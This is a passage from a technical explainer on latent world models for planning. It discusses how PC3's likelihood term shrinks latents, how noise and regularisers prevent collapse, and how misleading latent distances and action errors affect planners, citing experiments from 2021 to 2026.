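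The two terms agree on the best F only because PC3's negatives are contexts, which makes the true dynamics an optimal critic. If the negatives are next latents, the optimal critic is the ratio p/q, and the terms conflict. In the example of the gently pushed block, the true probabilities of staying put, sliding and tipping over are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. When F is also the critic, with equal weight on the two terms and unlimited negatives, the best F gives 0.28, 0.54 and 0.17. It still predicts that the block will probably slide, and more data would not correct this error. Using separate networks for the critic and the forward model is therefore safer when the negatives are next latents.

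F must also be flexible enough to match the true dynamics. In PC3's example with two transitions, the correct prediction is 1. If the programmer fixes F's width at 1, the prediction that maximises the objective is 1.17 when the terms have equal weight and 1.68 when the likelihood term has a tenth of the weight. If training can also adjust the width, the true dynamics maximise both terms.

### Why the likelihood term shrinks the latents

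The likelihood term, unlike the contrastive score, depends on the scale of the latents. If the encoder shrinks three-dimensional latents to a tenth of their length, and F shrinks its predictions and its width to match, the term rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, although F is no better at predicting the robot's movements. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 6.9 nats, without limit.

Shu and colleagues observed this when they trained PC3 without noise. The mean squared length of the latents fell from 16.2 to 0.04, so a typical latent was about 20 times shorter. The likelihood term rose from 2.13 to 20.83, but time at the goal fell from 99.1% to 65.2% in the balance task and from 58.4% to zero in swing-up. The contrastive score also fell, from 4.58 to 3.27, which suggests that the encoder lost information as well as shrinking the latents.

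The scale of the latents alone could have harmed planning. Making the latents 20 times shorter divides the squared distances in the planner's cost by about 400. Unless the weights in the cost change too, the penalty for applying torque may then outweigh the gain from moving closer to the goal, and the lowest-cost plan may be to leave the pendulum hanging.

The likelihood of 20.83 also doesn't mean that F was more faithful here than in the full model. Likelihoods measured with different encoders are hard to compare, since a change of scale can raise them by any amount.

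### How noise sets a scale

The noise that PC3 adds to each next latent limits how far the likelihood term can rise. If the noise has width σ and the latents have n coordinates, the term cannot exceed

$$-\frac{n}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$$

Shrinking the latents still makes F's errors smaller relative to the noise, but this improves the likelihood less and less as it approaches this limit. The noise also makes the contrastive score depend on scale, because latents that are close together are harder to tell apart under noise, which makes the matching test harder. The contrastive score therefore pushes the latents apart while the likelihood term pulls them together.

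A calculation for Gaussian latents shows where the two balance. Let s be the spread of one latent coordinate before the noise, u the share of its variance that F can't predict, and w the weight of the likelihood term relative to the contrastive score. With unlimited negatives and the best width for F, the weighted sum is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln(s^2+\sigma^2) - \frac{1+w}{2}\ln(u s^2+\sigma^2) + \text{constant}$$

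Setting the slope to zero gives the best spread:

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1-(1+w)\,u}{w\,u}$$

If the right side is negative, the sum is highest at s = 0, which is collapse.

| Share of variance F can't predict | Best spread, w = 1 | Best spread, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9σ | 31σ |
| 10% | 2.8σ | 9.4σ |
| 50% | 0 | 3.0σ |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

So noise prevents collapse only if F can already predict enough of the next latent. At the start of training, F predicts almost nothing, so shrinking the latents may be the quickest way to improve the sum. Reducing the weight of the likelihood term lowers this risk. The calculation treats u as fixed, but u changes as E and F improve during training, so the calculation can show only which way the objective pushes at a given moment.

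### Temporal Predictive Coding

Nguyen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021 when they brought PC3's objective to a Dreamer-style agent. In PC3 the context is a single latent and action. Their forward model is a recurrent network that summarises all the earlier latents and actions. Training maximises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the contrastive score, with histories from unrelated recordings as negatives (weight 1);
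- the likelihood term (weight 0.1);
- a "static" contrastive score that compares images from the same moment (weight 1);
- the log-probability of the observed reward given the latent (weight 1).

They also added noise to the next latents, as in PC3, but it did not prevent collapse, and they don't explain why. The calculation above suggests that this may be because F predicts badly much of the time. The agent starts with only five recordings of random actions and has to train F on new kinds of data as its behaviour changes.

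The static term solves this by pushing latents apart whether or not F can predict them. Its critic compares two images in a batch by applying a bell curve of fixed width to the distance between their latents. An image is always at distance zero from itself, so the term can only be increased by moving the latents of different images further apart.

To choose the weight of the likelihood term, they tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on one task, in which the agent swings up a pole attached to a cart. Larger weights led to collapse, as the calculation suggests. They then used 0.1 for all tasks.

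The ablations covered three tasks with three training runs each. Without the static term, training was unstable, the latents collapsed and the agent performed poorly. Without the temporal contrastive score, the agent failed on all three tasks, so keeping the latents distinct was not enough. The static term rewards the encoder for recording anything that distinguishes two images, including the background, while the temporal score rewards it for recording what can be predicted from the past. In a separate test with a new random background in every frame, the full method worked, but Dreamer and the version without the temporal score did not.

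They also added noise to F's inputs during training, to prepare F for its own noisy samples in a rollout. The noise had the same width that F predicted for its own errors.

*Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (You, Arenz and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar design, combining an InfoNCE term with a separate network trained to predict the next latent by squared error. Another contrastive term compares the predictions from two crops of the same image, so that the predictions do not depend on how the image is cropped. The agent learned faster than earlier methods on simulated control tasks. But it used the forward model only to train the encoder and chose its actions with an ordinary policy network, so the result doesn't show whether the model was accurate enough for planning.

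### Models without a decoder in 2026

The more recent models no longer use the forward model as the critic. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li trains the forward model F with the KL term described earlier, which compares F's distribution over the next latent with the encoder's.

Unlike the likelihood term, a KL divergence doesn't change if both distributions shrink by the same factor, so shrinking the latents doesn't lower it. An encoder that ignores the image can still minimise it, because F can then match the encoder's output perfectly. The contrastive term on image patches prevents this by requiring the latent to identify the correct future image.

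Li also tested an agent that learned without negatives, by predicting the output of a slowly updated copy of its encoder. With plain backgrounds, it did about as well as the contrastive agent. When coloured balls moved across the background, the agent without negatives stayed near its starting performance on all three tasks. The agents used the same kind of forward model, KL term and policy training, so the difference must have come from what their encoders recorded. The experiments were small, with three training runs per task, and used an older version of Dreamer's architecture.

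*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) also trains the forward model with a KL term, but uses no negatives. An extra network predicts the encoder's next output from the history. Across each batch, the loss pushes the correlation between each predicted coordinate and the matching actual one towards 1, and the correlations between all other pairs towards 0. An encoder that has collapsed to a constant output can't satisfy this, because a constant has no correlation with anything. Training also treats the actual output as a fixed target, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

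Correlation does not depend on scale, and neither does the contrastive score, so predictions a hundred times too large would have the same loss. This is harmless here because the rollouts use the KL-trained forward model instead of the extra network.

Bredis and colleagues tested the agent against DreamerV3 and two decoder-free agents on four navigation tasks that require memory, with five training runs each and models of equal size. It outperformed all three on these tasks and matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks. When they changed the target from the next output to the current one, nearly all of the improvement on the navigation tasks disappeared, so prediction across time mattered more than removing the decoder.

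Maes and colleagues use an even simpler model. They train the forward model on squared prediction error and use the Gaussian regulariser to prevent collapse. The regulariser projects each batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look like a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every possible projection has this shape, the latents' joint distribution is Gaussian too. Because the standard deviation must be 1, the encoder can't reduce the prediction error by shrinking the latents.

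The regulariser is essential. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) reports that removing it lowered prediction error about ten-thousandfold, while planning success fell on all four tasks. PC3 without noise fails in the same way.

With the regulariser, the model planned better on PushT and Reacher than two earlier latent models, PLDM and DINO-WM, although DINO-WM did slightly better on Cube. The regularised model did worse than both in Two-Room, the simplest task, where a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Yet a linear readout recovered the dot's position from the regularised model's latents as accurately as from PLDM's, with a correlation of 0.996. Maes and colleagues concluded that the latents contained the necessary information, and that the forward model or the planning procedure probably caused the poor result.

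### A latent distance that misleads the planner

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) examined a reproduction of this model in Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away in the recorded data, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The forward model was not the main problem. Singh rolled it out along recorded actions and compared its predictions with the encoded images. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even after 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

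The trouble was the distance between latents, which the planner tries to minimise. It barely changed once two positions were moderately far apart.

| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

A plan that ends 200 units from the goal can therefore look slightly better than one that ends 100 units away. Of the 37 failures at the longer range, 26 ended further from the goal than they began.

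Even a faithful forward model can't correct this, because it predicts where the encoder would place the real outcome. Suppose an encoder maps a corridor onto an arc of a circle of radius 1, with one degree for each unit of length. Positions 60 units apart have latents at distance 1, and positions 180 units apart have latents at distance 2, but at 300 units the distance is back to 1. F could predict every latent perfectly, and a planner at one end of the corridor would still treat the other end as close.

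Singh then changed only the planner's cost, keeping the same encoder and forward model. Using the distance between positions read out from the latents as the cost raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Instead using a small network that estimated the number of steps between two latents raised it to 98%. This network reflected straight-line distance less accurately, but it gave pairs of points on opposite sides of the wall a cost 24% higher than equally distant pairs in the same room. The original latent distance gave them a cost 4% lower.

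Across four versions of the model, those whose latent distances better ranked true distances more often reached distant goals. The version with the largest prediction error planned best, reaching 80% of these goals. The most accurate version reached 26%, while the weights released by Maes and colleagues, which had more than three times its error, reached 14%. Singh's description of the order as the reverse of prediction accuracy is therefore not quite right. The versions also differed in several training settings, and each was trained only once.

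The forward model's accuracy still mattered when the planning cost changed. With the released weights, planning reached 34% of distant goals when the cost came from the network that estimated steps, and 70% when it came from the simpler position readout. The forward model's predictions were less like real latents, and the step network gave unreliable estimates for them. A learned cost may therefore require a more accurate forward model than a simple cost does.

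### Planning with the true dynamics

A direct way to measure how much the forward model limits planning is to replace it with the environment itself. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation with the model of Maes and colleagues. They ran the simulator for every candidate plan and encoded the result, keeping the encoder, the distance to the goal and the number of candidates the same.

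| Task | Learned forward model | True dynamics | With guidance from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Each figure covers 600 episodes, so chance could explain the small drop in Two-Room. The gain on Cube is larger and removes nearly a third of the failures. But most failures remained even though the planner had a perfect forward model.

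Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the search. The planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in all. If one random sequence in 100,000 reached the goal and the cost function gave no guidance, the chance of finding one would be about 9%. They found no successful sequence among the candidates at either planning stage in 86 of the 87 Two-Room failures and 127 of the 139 Cube failures.

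This evidence doesn't fully distinguish a bad search from a misleading distance. When the candidates included any successful plans, about 94% of the candidates were successful, which suggests that the search had already narrowed by the time they were counted. A misleading distance could have led the search to discard promising plans earlier. In Singh's experiment, the same number of candidates was enough to reach nearly all the distant goals once the planner used a better cost function.

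The remedy in the last column of the table helps with both problems. The planner starts its search near the actions from a recorded demonstration with a similar start and goal. It also adds a contrastive critic's score to the predicted distance. The critic compares a start and goal with a sequence of actions. Planning with the learned forward model and this remedy did better than planning with the true dynamics alone. However, the remedy needs suitable demonstrations, and it gave almost no improvement on Reacher, where it usually fell back on the original planner.

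### Errors that change the choice of plan

Average prediction error can also hide the errors that matter most to a planner. Min and colleagues started a simulator from the same state many times and tried a different plan each time. Let $p_j$ be the final latent that the model predicts for plan j, $z_j$ the latent of the real outcome, and $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ their averages over the plans. The mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

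$$\text{average of } |p_j-z_j|^2 = |\bar p-\bar z|^2 + \text{average of } |(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)|^2$$

The shared error, $|\bar p-\bar z|^2$, measures the mistake common to all the plans. The remainder, the action error, measures mistakes about how the plans differ.

In this invented example, the latent is a single number and the goal is at 10.

| | Outcome of plan 1 | Outcome of plan 2 | Mean squared error | Plan chosen |
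|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 25 | 2 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 |

Model A has only shared error, and planning with it selects the correct plan. Model B's total error is less than a tenth as large, but it is all action error, and planning with it selects the wrong plan. Shared error can also lead to the wrong plan. If the goal were at 3, planning with model A would wrongly select plan 1. With several coordinates, shared error can change the order of the plans only if it is in a direction in which they differ.

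Min and colleagues tested four other latent models on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 plans from each state. The shared error was clearly larger than the action error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of the 14, correcting only the action error ranked the plans better and chose a better top 30 than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Correcting only the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16. However, when they carried out the selected actions with the model of Maes and colleagues, correcting the shared error worked better on PushT and Reacher, so neither correction is best in general.

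They also measured how much of that model's error in ranking plans came from its predictions and how much from its latent distance to the goal. They used the rank correlation between latent and real distance, which is 1 if both put the plans in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On Reacher, the correlation was 0.46 with predicted outcomes and 0.98 with encoded real ones, so prediction caused nearly all of the error. On PushT, using real outcomes raised it only from 0.19 to 0.63, so the latent distance also caused some of the error. On Cube, it was near zero in both cases, for this model and the four others.

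The latent distance may be able to tell success from failure without being able to order similar plans. This would explain why the Cube result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that the latent distance usually ranked a successful plan first if there was one. Min and colleagues compared plans from the end of a search, which would already resemble one another.

Training on squared error can make the action error harder to fix. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the real ones, and c the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if F gets their direction exactly right. The action error, relative to the size of the real differences, is

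$$(1-c^2) + (g-c)^2$$

If c is 0.3, predicting differences of the right size gives an error of 1.40, while shrinking them to 30% of that size reduces the error to 0.91. Training can therefore lower the error by making all the plans look more alike, even if the model learns nothing more about what the actions do. On PushT, further training on squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 in predictions 20 model steps ahead, with no clear improvement in direction.

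Correcting this in training has not yet reliably improved planning. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the forward model in 72 runs with six objectives, some of which targeted the differences between plans. On Reacher, one objective reduced the action error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training, but planning success changed by −2.3 percentage points (uncertainty range −8.1 to 3.5). None of the new objectives they tested in full planning was confirmed to improve on ordinary training. The corrections that used real outcomes show where better predictions could help, but a robot doesn't have those outcomes when it plans.

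### Can the model's transitions reveal the action?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for a better predictor of planning success than prediction error. They froze each trained model and trained a small network to recover the action from two successive real latents. On Cube, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this network's accuracy and 0.50 with the forward model's prediction accuracy. If different actions produce nearly the same change in the latents, even an accurate forward model gives the planner little basis for choosing between them.

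Chen and colleagues also trained a network to recover the action from the current latent and F's prediction. F receives the action as an input, so it could make the action easy to recover without improving the prediction, for example by copying the action into a coordinate that hardly changes in real transitions. To detect this, they trained the recovery network on predicted transitions and tested it on real ones, and vice versa.

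To see which kind of recovery helps planning, they added it to the training of Maes and colleagues' model. The difference is clearest in the Cube results.

| Training on Cube | Error in recovering the action, real transitions | Error, predicted transitions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.37 | 74% |
| Recovery from real transitions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Recovery from predicted transitions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 78% |
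| Both | 0.15 | 0.09 | 84% |

Training on predicted transitions made the action easier to recover from F's output than training on real transitions did, but it improved planning less. A recovery network trained on those predictions did much worse on real transitions, so F had learned to represent the action in a way that the encoder did not. Training on real transitions changed the latents themselves, and F's predictions changed with them.

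On the easier tasks, it mattered less whether training used predicted or real transitions. Training on predicted transitions raised success from 87% to 94% in Two-Room and from 96% to 100% on PushT, while training on real transitions reached 92% and 100%. Planning may still work when predicted and real transitions differ, if the task leaves enough room for error.
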